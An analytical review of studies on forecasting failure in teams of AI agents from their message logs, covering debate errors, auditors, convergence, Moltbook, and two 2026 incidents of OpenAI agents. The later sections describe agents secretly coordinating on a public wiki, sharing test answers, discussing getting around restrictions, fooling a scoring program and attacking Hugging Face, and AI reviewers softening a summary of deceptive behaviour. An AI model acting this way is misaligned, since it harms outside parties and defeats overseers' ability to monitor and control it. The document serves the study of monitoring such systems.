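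Choosing a word is very different from breaking a rule or running out of energy, and the agents in the main experiment gave only the word they chose. In another version, agents also gave short reasons for their choices. Bias still grew with group size, but the cost of running the conversations kept the researchers from testing populations as large as those in the main experiment.

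## Message-log studies: predicting failure in teams of AI agents

Teams of agents that answer questions or write code are much easier to study than simulated towns. Researchers can tell whether a team failed by checking its work against the correct answer, and failures are common, so they have been able to score warnings on hundreds of runs. These studies are the closest anyone has come to testing whether agents' message logs can be used to predict that something will go wrong, although a wrong answer is not a breakdown like a norm collapsing or a fight breaking out.

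### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 runs with expert annotators. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The resulting list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has become a standard reference. The later version of the paper comes with more than 1,600 labelled runs.

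MAST sorts the failures into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes with examples. Some come from the system's design, as when a team has no rule for when to stop. Others arise between agents; for instance, one may ignore what another told it. The rest are failures to check the result properly.

An operator could use MAST as a list of failures to look for, but it does not show which of them appear early enough to serve as warnings. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the runs behind MAST all came from teams that shared a workspace and a program directing them. Agents that work for different owners and keep private records also fail in ways that MAST does not include. MAST should therefore be more useful for ten purchasing agents in one company than for the agents of rival firms on a marketplace.

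### What goes wrong in a debate

Pitre and colleagues studied teams that work by discussion. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight collections of questions and programming problems, mostly with three, five or seven agents. In a typical debate, the agents first answered separately and stated how confident they were. In later rounds they saw one another's answers, confidence and reasoning, and could change their answers. The debate ended when all the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed after the fifth round, a moderator chose an answer.

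The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of debate. Language models then labelled the errors in those 3,211 debates, often finding several in one.

| Type of error | Example | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus | Agreeing before anyone has checked the answer | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator choosing the wrong answer | 53.0% |
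| Use of tools or evidence | Ignoring a search result | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | Misreading the question | 43.3% |
| Communication | An agent contributing nothing useful | 14.2% |

The labels describe errors fairly reliably. People who had not seen the list described what went wrong in 200 of the debates, and 93.4 percent of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed categories.

But errors are also common in successful debates. The researchers labelled 500 of these in a similar way and found at least one error in 91.2 percent. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates. A monitor that raised an alarm at every error would therefore flag nearly every debate, whatever the outcome.

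Some errors do seem to be more common in failed debates than in successful ones. According to the labels, premature consensus, in which agents agree without checking, occurred in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a mistaken view of the question after a correction, occurred in 60 percent and 8 percent respectively. However, the instructions for labelling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, whereas the model that labelled the successful ones was not told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference and interpret only the large gaps.

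The labelling may partly explain even the large gaps. For their forecasting test, the researchers built a separate set of 304 debates, with one correct and one incorrect debate for each question. This time they withheld the outcomes from the labelling model, and it marked each of the three errors in the test, including premature consensus, almost equally often in correct and incorrect debates. Predicting one of these errors therefore does not amount to predicting that the team will fail.

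Sequences of errors can also look more predictive than they are. When agents ignored a tool's result, premature consensus followed in 70.7 percent of debates, but judging by comparable debates in which no agent had done so, it would have occurred in about 52 percent anyway. Only 11.6 percent of debates with premature consensus later had an ignored tool result, but that is almost three times the usual rate.

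### Forecasting an error one round ahead

In the forecasting test, Pitre and colleagues used a random forest to predict, after each round, whether a given error would begin in the next one. The three errors were premature consensus, failure to resolve a disagreement, and failure to recover after an agent had declined to answer. The model's input was 40 measurements of the debate so far, including how many different answers the agents had given, how many agents had just changed their answer, whether any had switched back to an earlier one, and how confident they said they were. The input did not include the wording of any message.

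They trained it on 151 pairs of debates, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this until they had tested it on every pair. They compared it with a simple rule based on the round number, whether the agents disagreed, and how many answers were under consideration. They also gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, the task, definitions of the errors and every message so far, and asked it to judge each debate by answering yes or no for each error. The table shows the AUROC.

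| Error | Simple rule | Language-model judge | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Unresolved disagreement | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| No recovery after an unknown answer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The judge, the only forecaster that used the messages' wording, came last for two of the three errors. This was not a fair test of text, so it does not show that operators should count changes of position and ignore what agents write. The judge was a small model, already old by late 2026, and had no training examples, while the random forest was trained on 302 debates at a time. AUROC also penalises a forecaster that outputs only yes or no, because those outputs cannot rank one risky debate above another.

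That penalty is only part of the explanation. The judge's warnings of premature consensus were right 46 percent of the time, hardly better than the 45 percent for the simple rule, which gave a warning in almost every debate.

A fairer test would combine the same 40 measurements with a score based on the messages. The random forest already used some of what agents tell one another, namely their answers and confidence scores. For the ten purchasing agents, the equivalent would be tracking which supplier each agent supports and how often it switches, without analysing the tone of the arguments.

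The 0.96 for the last error is less impressive than it looks because, by definition, this error can happen only after an obvious sign, an agent declining to answer. A rule that warned whenever an agent declined to answer caught 92 percent of the errors, and 74 percent of its warnings were right. The random forest's warnings were right more often, at 88 percent, but it caught only 74 percent of the errors.

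According to the paper's introduction, monitors based on its taxonomy achieve "very high recall" for persistent wrong framing, premature consensus and oscillating consensus. Of these, only premature consensus was among the three errors tested. The random forest's recall ranged from 0.69 to 0.74. The simple rule's recall was much higher, from 0.89 to 0.97, but only because it warned so often.

Precision would also be lower outside the laboratory. Premature consensus occurred in 44 percent of the test debates, and 60 percent of the random forest's warnings about it were right, which implies false alarms in about 36 percent of the debates without premature consensus. If only 1 percent of debates contained premature consensus, about 2 in 100 warnings would be right. The same calculation gives about 14 in 100 for failure to recover after an unknown answer.

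An operator can also predict a lot about failure before reading any of the agents' messages. On two collections of questions, giving the agents access to supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

### Alarms that come after the error

AgentForesight, the online auditor described at the start, follows a run step by step and raises an alarm when it finds the decisive error. To train and test it, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,272 runs in mathematics, programming and research tasks. The team succeeded without a serious mistake in 1,158 of these and failed in 1,114. The researchers created more than half of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run, so that they knew where the error was. For the other failures, language models proposed which step was decisive and checked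 each other's proposals.

The auditor is a small language model with 7 billion parameters. It was first trained on pairs of logs that were identical except that one included the decisive error as its last step. The correct response was to continue after the shorter log and raise an alarm after the longer one. A second stage rewarded the auditor for naming the right step and agent.

In the test, it raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs and in 4 of 169 successful ones. The table compares it with larger general-purpose models that had no such training. The middle three columns show when each auditor raised the alarm in the failed runs it flagged.

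| Auditor | Before the error | At the error | After the error | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 40.0% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.3% | 47.9% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.1% | 35.0% | 12.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 38.9% | 10.4% | 85.8% |

AgentForesight almost never raised an alarm before the error, so it detects errors rather than forecasting them. Half of GPT-4.1's alarms came early, but it also raised alarms in 86 percent of the runs that succeeded, so most of its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to fall in runs that later failed.

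AgentForesight's false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is far lower than any in the studies of human conversations. If 1 percent of runs failed, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The test produced only four false alarms, though, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 6 percent.

The choice of successful runs also made the test easier. The researchers removed any run in which a tool had failed or an agent had strayed from its goal, even if the team had recovered. They sensibly wanted to avoid teaching the auditor to ignore real mistakes. But if Pitre and colleagues are right that nine in ten successful debates contain an error, a deployed auditor would mostly monitor the kind of run this test left out. Three of the four false alarms came in mathematics runs where an agent seemed to find an error and then corrected itself, which suggests that the excluded kind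 of run would cause many more.

Late alarms can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues rewound each of the 163 failed runs to just before the step the auditor had flagged, gave the responsible agent the auditor's explanation and let the team continue. This rescued 107 runs, or 65.6 percent, compared with 72 when GPT-4.1 was the auditor. Some would probably have succeeded on a retry without the explanation, especially those that had succeeded before the researchers inserted an error. The experiment also left out successful runs, so it does not show how much harm false alarms would do.

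These results don't isolate the value of the agents' public messages, because the auditor also reads tool calls, their results and, where the log contains them, the agents' thoughts. It might have found many of the errors by seeing a failed calculation or a wrong search result, without reading what the agents told each other.

### Debates that drift off the problem

A team can also get worse gradually. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, use the term "problem drift" for a debate whose answers deteriorate as it goes on. They had three agents discuss each problem for seven rounds and scored the group's answer after every round. If *M* is that score, from 0 to 1, the change in round *r* is

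$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M_r - M_{r-1}$$

and a debate drifts when these changes add up to less than zero over a series of rounds. A group that scores 1, 1 and 0 in three successive rounds has drifted by −1.

Drift affected 75 to 89 percent of debates on writing tasks such as summarising and translating. Agents kept making small changes of wording, each of which could lower the score slightly. Drift affected 7 to 21 percent of debates on the other tasks, which had more definite answers, but the damage was worse because the group usually went from a right answer to a wrong one. Between 9 and 45 percent of the drifting debates recovered, depending on the task.

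Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They most often reported a lack of progress, in 35 percent of cases, with agents repeating one another or arguing in circles. Poor feedback came next at 26 percent. In 17 percent of the excerpts they found none of the listed errors, even though the score had fallen. The experts saw only the round when the drift occurred and the one before it, so their answers describe what drift looks like but not what happens several rounds earlier.

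Becker and colleagues also tested a detector that used a language model of the same kind as the agents to compare the group's latest answer with its previous one and decide whether the debate was drifting. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it caught 57 percent of the cases with drift and correctly identified 92 percent of the cases without drift, but only 15 percent of its warnings were correct.

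Given those three figures, the formula for precision implies that about 2.4 percent of the comparisons involved drift. A forecaster that never warned would therefore have been right about 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the detector.

The detector was still worth using. Over seven rounds, the groups' accuracy fell by 4.65 percentage points on average, but by only 2.59 points when they redid each round the detector flagged. Redoing a round takes little effort and rarely harms a good debate, so a detector can help even if it is wrong 85 percent of the time.

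### When agents start to sound alike

If agents that have stopped making progress repeat one another, their messages should become more similar. This makes convergence an attractive warning sign, because software can measure it without knowing the right answer or the rules the group should follow. The usual method turns each stretch of messages into an embedding, *e*, and calculates the distance between two stretches as

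$$d = 1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)$$

which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the meanings move apart.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal, in 15 runs using five models. The agents kept introducing new words, but what they said stayed close to where they had begun. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19. Reddit discussions on matched topics ranged more widely. The researchers tried 13 ways of making the agents' talk more varied, including mixing models, and none reliably worked. The pattern also appeared when a single model talked to itself.

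Unusually fast or strong convergence might help identify a group that is about to fail, but convergence alone cannot if it happens in nearly every long conversation. Kong and colleagues used the first 50 rounds to predict how far each model's conversations would eventually move, with an average error of 0.06. The distances in the 15 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.056, so guessing the overall average every time would probably have done as well.

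Agents can also converge without influencing one another. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) measured how much GPT-4o agents changed their assessments of gender stereotypes from one round to the next. In groups of five, showing agents what the others thought reduced these changes by about 20 percent compared with isolated agents. Unrelated text from Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the content of the messages mattered. But the messages also reminded each agent of its own previous answer, which could account for some of the added consistency. The effect disappeared as soon as the messages stopped, and it seemed to reverse in groups of three.

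In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three models repeatedly read posts from a shared collection and each wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. The collection began with 20 human posts and gradually filled with the models' own. At first, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while another wrote about big companies adopting cryptocurrency. After 60 rounds, all three wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, regulation and market volatility. The measured distance between the models fell from over 20 to about 5. This distance is on a different scale from the one above.

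None of these three experiments recorded whether a group failed, so they show that convergence can be measured but not that it predicts failure. If the purchasing agents' messages became more alike, an operator would not know whether the agents had sensibly settled on the best supplier or had all copied one agent's mistake, because the messages could look the same in both cases.

Agreement can be a good sign. When all the agents in Pitre and colleagues' debates agreed in the first round, their answer was right about 82 percent of the time. When the debate went on longer, it was right 46 percent of the time, probably in part because harder questions cause more disagreement. The agents' stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. It rose by 5.5 points in debates that ended correctly and by 10.5 in those that did not, and even the groups that were wrong finished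 about 89 percent confident.

To tell healthy agreement from copying, a monitor would need to know what the agreement is based on. It could check whether each agent reached the answer before seeing the others', or whether any agent had looked up the supplier's price. The record of answers and actions contains these facts, but similarity scores don't use them.

### A score that measured length

In *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*, a developer writing as JEONSEWON tested a related idea using two proposed warning signs. One was a decline in new information, measured by how much each message differed in meaning from earlier ones, and the other was a team repeating itself without making progress. Before seeing any results, the developer wrote down how to calculate the scores and set a target AUROC of 0.80. The result was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

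The developer then found that the score mostly measured how long each run lasted. Its correlation with length was 0.86. The score used the highest value reached at any point in a run, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high value. If, for example, each step had a 5 percent chance of looking alarming for no reason, a run of 10 steps would have a 40 percent chance of at least one alarming step, and a run of 50 steps would have a 92 percent chance.

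This is confounding, where a score tracks something other than what it appears to measure. If failed runs had been much longer than successful ones, the score could have looked like a good predictor of failure even if it added no information beyond the number of steps. CRAFT, the conversation forecaster, has the same weakness.

Using the average value instead of the highest removed most of the link with length and lowered the AUROC to 0.42. New information declined slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. The developer's explanation is that a team also stops saying new things when it is finishing its work.

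Fixing the method in advance was a strength of the experiment, but its result is weak evidence that such warnings cannot work. A language model decided which runs counted as failures, and it disagreed with human labels about 33 percent of the time. If those mistakes were random and half the runs had failed, even a perfect predictor would have scored only about 0.67, below the target of 0.80. Random mistakes would not explain the reversal, since they push a score towards 0.5. The experiment barely tested the idea about going round in circles, because only one of the seven frameworks recorded both the sender and recipient of messages.

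An operator can guard against the length problem by comparing all runs at the same point, such as after ten messages.

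## Deployed agents: what they wrote and who was reading

Researchers who study agents on the open internet usually have many messages but no list of failures to compare them with, because nobody grades the agents' work. The biggest example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In two other cases that year, groups of agents run by OpenAI caused harm, and their messages accumulated for days or weeks before people understood them.

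### What agents posted on Moltbook

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at set intervals and has it work through a checklist. On Moltbook, the checklist includes looking at the latest posts and perhaps commenting or posting. Each agent has a human owner, who can give it a personality and interests.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, sorted posts from the first days into six themes: the agents' own identity and consciousness, software tools, markets, community affairs, security, and helping humans. Their dataset had 122,438 posts, mostly neutral in tone. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, studied 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days. About half of the substantive posts were about technology and finance. Almost half of the comments were greetings, advertising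 or stock replies.

Dube and colleagues also found that fear was the most common emotion in the non-neutral text, at 43 percent. They inspected the OpenClaw software and concluded that an agent's text depends mainly on its personality file, its instructions and whatever else the model can see when it writes. They suspect that agents sound distressed about their own condition because they learned to write from humans. An operator would therefore learn very little from a constant level of fearful language, though a sudden rise might still be worth checking.

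Estimates of harmful content vary. The table compares results from *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), and *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and labelled some of them.

| | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled | 228,684 posts | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments |
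| Toxic, such as insults | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative, such as appeals to fear | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious, such as scams | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful content | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The two teams used nearly the same definitions, yet one found almost five times as much malicious content as the other. The inclusion of comments and a longer period may explain some of the gap, but the teams also labelled content differently. 10a Labs had a language model label the posts and a security expert check the ones it called malicious, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues gave each item the label of the hand-labelled examples it most resembled. An operator who changed classifiers while monitoring agents could easily mistake a difference of this size for a crisis.

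The evidence on whether agents enforce norms is contradictory. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 percent did. Replies to these posts were more likely than other replies to include cautions such as "unsafe" or "risky", which they interpret as agents regulating one another. A simpler explanation is that posts with instructions are more often about software, where "unsafe" and "risky" are everyday words.

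Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and open disagreement accounted for 0.01 percent of the links between comments and posts. The two results can both be true, since agents might write cautious replies without downvoting anyone. But a norm can collapse only if the group once followed it, and there is little sign that Moltbook's agents followed any norm of their own.

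### People behind the accounts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of these posts. Li reports that security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that anyone could post under any agent's name.

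Li's method relies on OpenClaw's schedule. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{t}}$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average gap between an account's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people.

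The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over two weeks. Li's method requires at least five posts per account, and 82 percent of accounts had fewer. Of the accounts Li could classify, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li therefore identified human influence in just under 10 percent of all accounts, and autonomy in under 3 percent.

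Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly regular account. Claims of consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range, but such posts became seven times rarer after the site shut down for a security repair and reopened, so Li attributes them to people too. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions, and the evidence on talk of a secret language was mixed.

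This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li had usable timing for only four of the six first posters. Since about 15 percent of classifiable accounts were regular, four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time. The fall in anti-human posts doesn't show who wrote them either, because the phrase "my human" also became four times rarer after the shutdown, even though it came from the site's instructions.

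Agents that posted on schedule could also have looked irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted exactly on schedule, with ten four-hour gaps followed by forty half-hour gaps, would have a CoV of about 1.2, and Li's rule would class it as human-influenced.

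Li checked the method mainly against the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 88 percent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 37 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts. But an attentive owner might log an agent in quickly without writing its posts. Li also gives the opposite account elsewhere in the paper, explaining a rise in regular accounts after the restart by saying that scheduled agents came back before people did.

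Regular timing is therefore good evidence that software is posting, but irregular timing does not prove that a person is behind the posts. Some of the agents' reflections on their own condition probably came from software. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents three agents that wrote about their own workings. Their records, in data timed to a fraction of a second, show machine signatures that Lewis says rule out the possibility that a person was controlling them.

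Tracing a particular post to its source is more convincing than analyzing its timing. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit AI safety group, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that they led to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. People were probably involved in much of the alarming material, but nobody knows how much.

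A warning sign that an operator finds on Moltbook may reflect what people do rather than what agents do. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that every account was non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it. One account in the study published 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests software, but a person may still have told the software what to say.

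Writing style might help show who wrote a message. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program correctly identified which account had written a text 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent of the time on Reddit. If agents write that consistently, a sudden change of style could show that somebody else had taken over an account, although a new model or a new personality file would also change the style. The operator of the ten purchasing agents can avoid most of this guesswork by recording who or what sent each message.

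### What a Moltbook forecast could predict

None of these studies tests whether posts gave warning of a later event. Manik and Wang say they had no information on whether any agent carried out the instructions it read. If one did, it acted on its owner's computer, where researchers couldn't see it.

The site's history contains some abrupt changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instructions that Moltbook gives its agents and found six revisions. After limits on new agents took effect on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88 percent. After the checklist was redesigned around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48 percent. A forecaster who read only the agents' posts could hardly have predicted either change, since the people running the site made the decisions.

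The nearest thing to a breakdown involved cryptocurrency posts. On 14 February the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. Its share of posts there fell from 40.5 percent in the week before to 35.7 percent in the week after, and to 15.1 percent by the week before 25 February. Then it jumped to 53.1 percent. A forecaster on 24 February could have tried to predict that jump and later checked the prediction against the count of offending posts.

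It would still be an awkward test. The figures give the share of posts, not the number of agents posting them, so a few busy accounts could have caused the whole rise. Some of the posts may have been permitted discussion. The site also changed two other rules on 25 February, and one of those changes probably contributed to the rise. There was only one such jump, so a forecaster who predicted it correctly might have been lucky.

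Simple counts can mislead here as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the February rule cut cryptocurrency posts by 83 percent. But their own figures imply that total posts in that community fell by about 80 percent over the same two weeks, so most of the decline had little to do with cryptocurrency.

A better outcome to predict would be one recorded outside the forum. Agents posted 12,470 addresses for Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network, and Zerhoudi and colleagues confirmed past transactions for 3,529 of them. A study could test whether posts urging agents to send money came before unusual payments to the addresses in those posts, using addresses from ordinary posts as a comparison. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) has 78 days of daily data, so a study could train a forecaster on earlier weeks and test it on later ones. It would still be hard to tell an agent's payment from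 its owner's.

### Posts that a moderator took for spam

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received 20 edits in the ten years before AI agents started posting there in May 2026. The agents appear to have been OpenAI's, working on timed tests that required them to look things up online. OpenAI had meant them to read the web but not write on it.

The timeline comes mainly from collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written by the researchers who uncovered the posts. The date of the moderator's first clean-up comes from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

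| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents post their first lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator clears the posts away as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents begin addressing one another and sharing test answers |
| 21 June | Computers linked to OpenAI first visit the site |
| 22 June | The agents' edits stop, except on 1 and 2 July |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
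| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents signed them with 3,700 different names. Two main topics were test answers and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

The moderator's mistake was reasonable, because unexplained lists of links on a neglected website are nearly always spam, and deleting them is the right response. Most of the revealing messages came later. Willison puts the number of edits in the week from 16 June at around 13,000. By then the text was much easier to interpret, because the agents called one another agents and about half had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The moderator was still deleting pages on 19 June, however, and may not have known whom to tell.

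The researchers who recognised the posts were searching the internet for rogue agents because a different group of OpenAI's agents had already made the news (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). They could also read the whole record at once, whereas the moderator on 2 June did not have the later messages and had no reason to suspect that AI agents might want to use an old German wiki.

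Someone at OpenAI may have understood much sooner. The edits stopped a day after the first visits from computers linked to the company, and the researchers infer that its staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. That would be 28 days after the first list of links and 75 days before the public heard about it. OpenAI has since called the episode misalignment, meaning the agents did not do what people intended. But it did not say when it learned of the episode, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

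### The attack on Hugging Face

The other group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and on the evening of 8 July one of these agents posted a request for help on what became the agents' main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

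Questions and requests were very common in the agents' messages on the first evening. Agents then increasingly shared ideas for cheating on the test, and by 10 July most messages were about fooling the program that scored it. That day some agents also began trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. The attack started early on 11 July. By that afternoon, about 700 agents had joined it and about 60 percent of messages were about it.

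Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July. METR dates the start to 11 July, eight days earlier, which fits Seetharaman and Satter's report that the attack went undetected for more than a week. The collusion.wiki timeline gives a start date of 9 July, but METR's date is probably better because METR had the agents' own records.

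METR found that once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand soon joined it. This is the case in the contagion model described earlier where each adopter quickly wins over several others. An operator who waited to see whether the idea would spread would have lost most of the morning.

The tone of the messages also doesn't seem to have been threatening, at least among the agents themselves. METR describes agents that were excited to find one another and inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. There were occasional conflicts, but on the whole the agents worked well together. A monitor looking for insults or quarrels, as many studies of human conversation and of Moltbook do, could have rated the board as healthy.

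### How much warning there was

The lead time depends on which event the reader was trying to forecast and which message counts as the warning. METR gives only the part of the day for some events, so the table assumes that early morning runs from midnight to 6 a.m., morning from 6 a.m. to noon, and evening from 6 p.m. to midnight.

| Event | Possible first warning | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents openly cooperate on the wiki, 16 June | First list of links, 24 May | 23 days |
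| Attack on Hugging Face, early 11 July | First message on the main board, evening of 8 July | 48 to 60 hours |
| Attack on Hugging Face, early 11 July | Agents turn to Hugging Face, morning of 10 July | 12 to 24 hours |

The 23 days are nearly useless as a measure of warning, because nobody reading a list of links had reason to expect organised cheating three weeks later. The 48 to 60 hours are a better measure, because someone who read the board on 9 July would have seen that agents were working together to cheat and could have stopped them. But that reader would have had no particular reason to expect an attack on an outside company. The useful lead time for the attack was a day at most, and much of that was overnight in Europe.

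These figures also hold only if someone was reading from the first message and understood it immediately. Without that assumption, detecting an attack quickly looks more valuable than forecasting it. A reader who noticed the attack on the afternoon of 11 July would not have forecast it, but would still have been about a week ahead of OpenAI.

Signs also appeared outside the messages. According to the collusion.wiki timeline, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to the company's tests and decided not to stop them. Between 4 and 6 July, an internal server failed under the load from agents, and OpenAI opened a security incident. These signs came before the first message on the main board. They concerned earlier activity, so they did not precisely predict the attack. Still, a fair test of the messages would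 have to measure what the messages added to such alerts.

The larger problem is that both cases come from looking back at trouble people already knew about. Measuring the precision of a warning such as "agents have set up an unauthorised message board" would require counting all the boards, including those that led to nothing. There may be many such boards. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. If agents had set up 50 boards and only one had led to an attack on another company, the warning would have had a precision of 2 percent.

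METR could not make that count. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR therefore had almost no records from the quieter weeks before, which would have shown how agents write when no attack follows. Nolan reports that people concerned with OpenAI's accountability criticized the narrow scope, but the scope matters just as much for forecasting.

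Volunteers have since kept finding sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported 12 more within a week of the first report. One of the original researchers told Reuters that all estimates were incomplete: "We have no idea how much is out there." On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation had noticed this itself.

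The new cases help, but they are still a biased sample. Researchers can find agents' messages only on public sites that keep old versions of their pages, and they look hardest where they already expect trouble. The sample may also be missing boards that led to no attack, which would lower a warning's precision, and attacks that nobody has connected to any messages, which would lower its recall.

In both of OpenAI's cases, though, an alarm from the start would have been correct whether or not an attack followed. The company had told one group of agents not to write on the internet and meant the other to work in isolation, so the first message in each case already showed that something had gone wrong. The operator of the purchasing agents has a harder job, because those agents are supposed to write to one another and only the content of their messages can show that they are planning something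 they shouldn't.

### What it cost to read the messages

Reading the Hugging Face messages by hand would have been slow. About 63,000 were ordinary messages rather than files, and at ten seconds each, one person would need 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them. The first thousand would take under three hours, so a person could have kept up at the beginning, but only if they knew where to look. Many messages were also strings of abbreviations and agents' names that made little sense to anyone who didn't know the surrounding events.

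The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing on its models, which OpenAI provided free. Besides the messages, they had around 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including private reasoning. That comes to roughly $300 per record, if the messages cost little to process.

Monitoring the public text alone would cost less than this. If the messages averaged 100 tokens, all 63,000 would come to about 6 million tokens. Many of the individual records ran to millions of tokens each, so the messages would be no longer than a few of those records, and a model could read them cheaply. The expense came from working out what the messages meant, which required tracing them back to the agents that wrote and read them.

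The AI readers' results were unreliable. One reader overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, a summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second reader, asked to check the summary, said it might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Part of its reason was that the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

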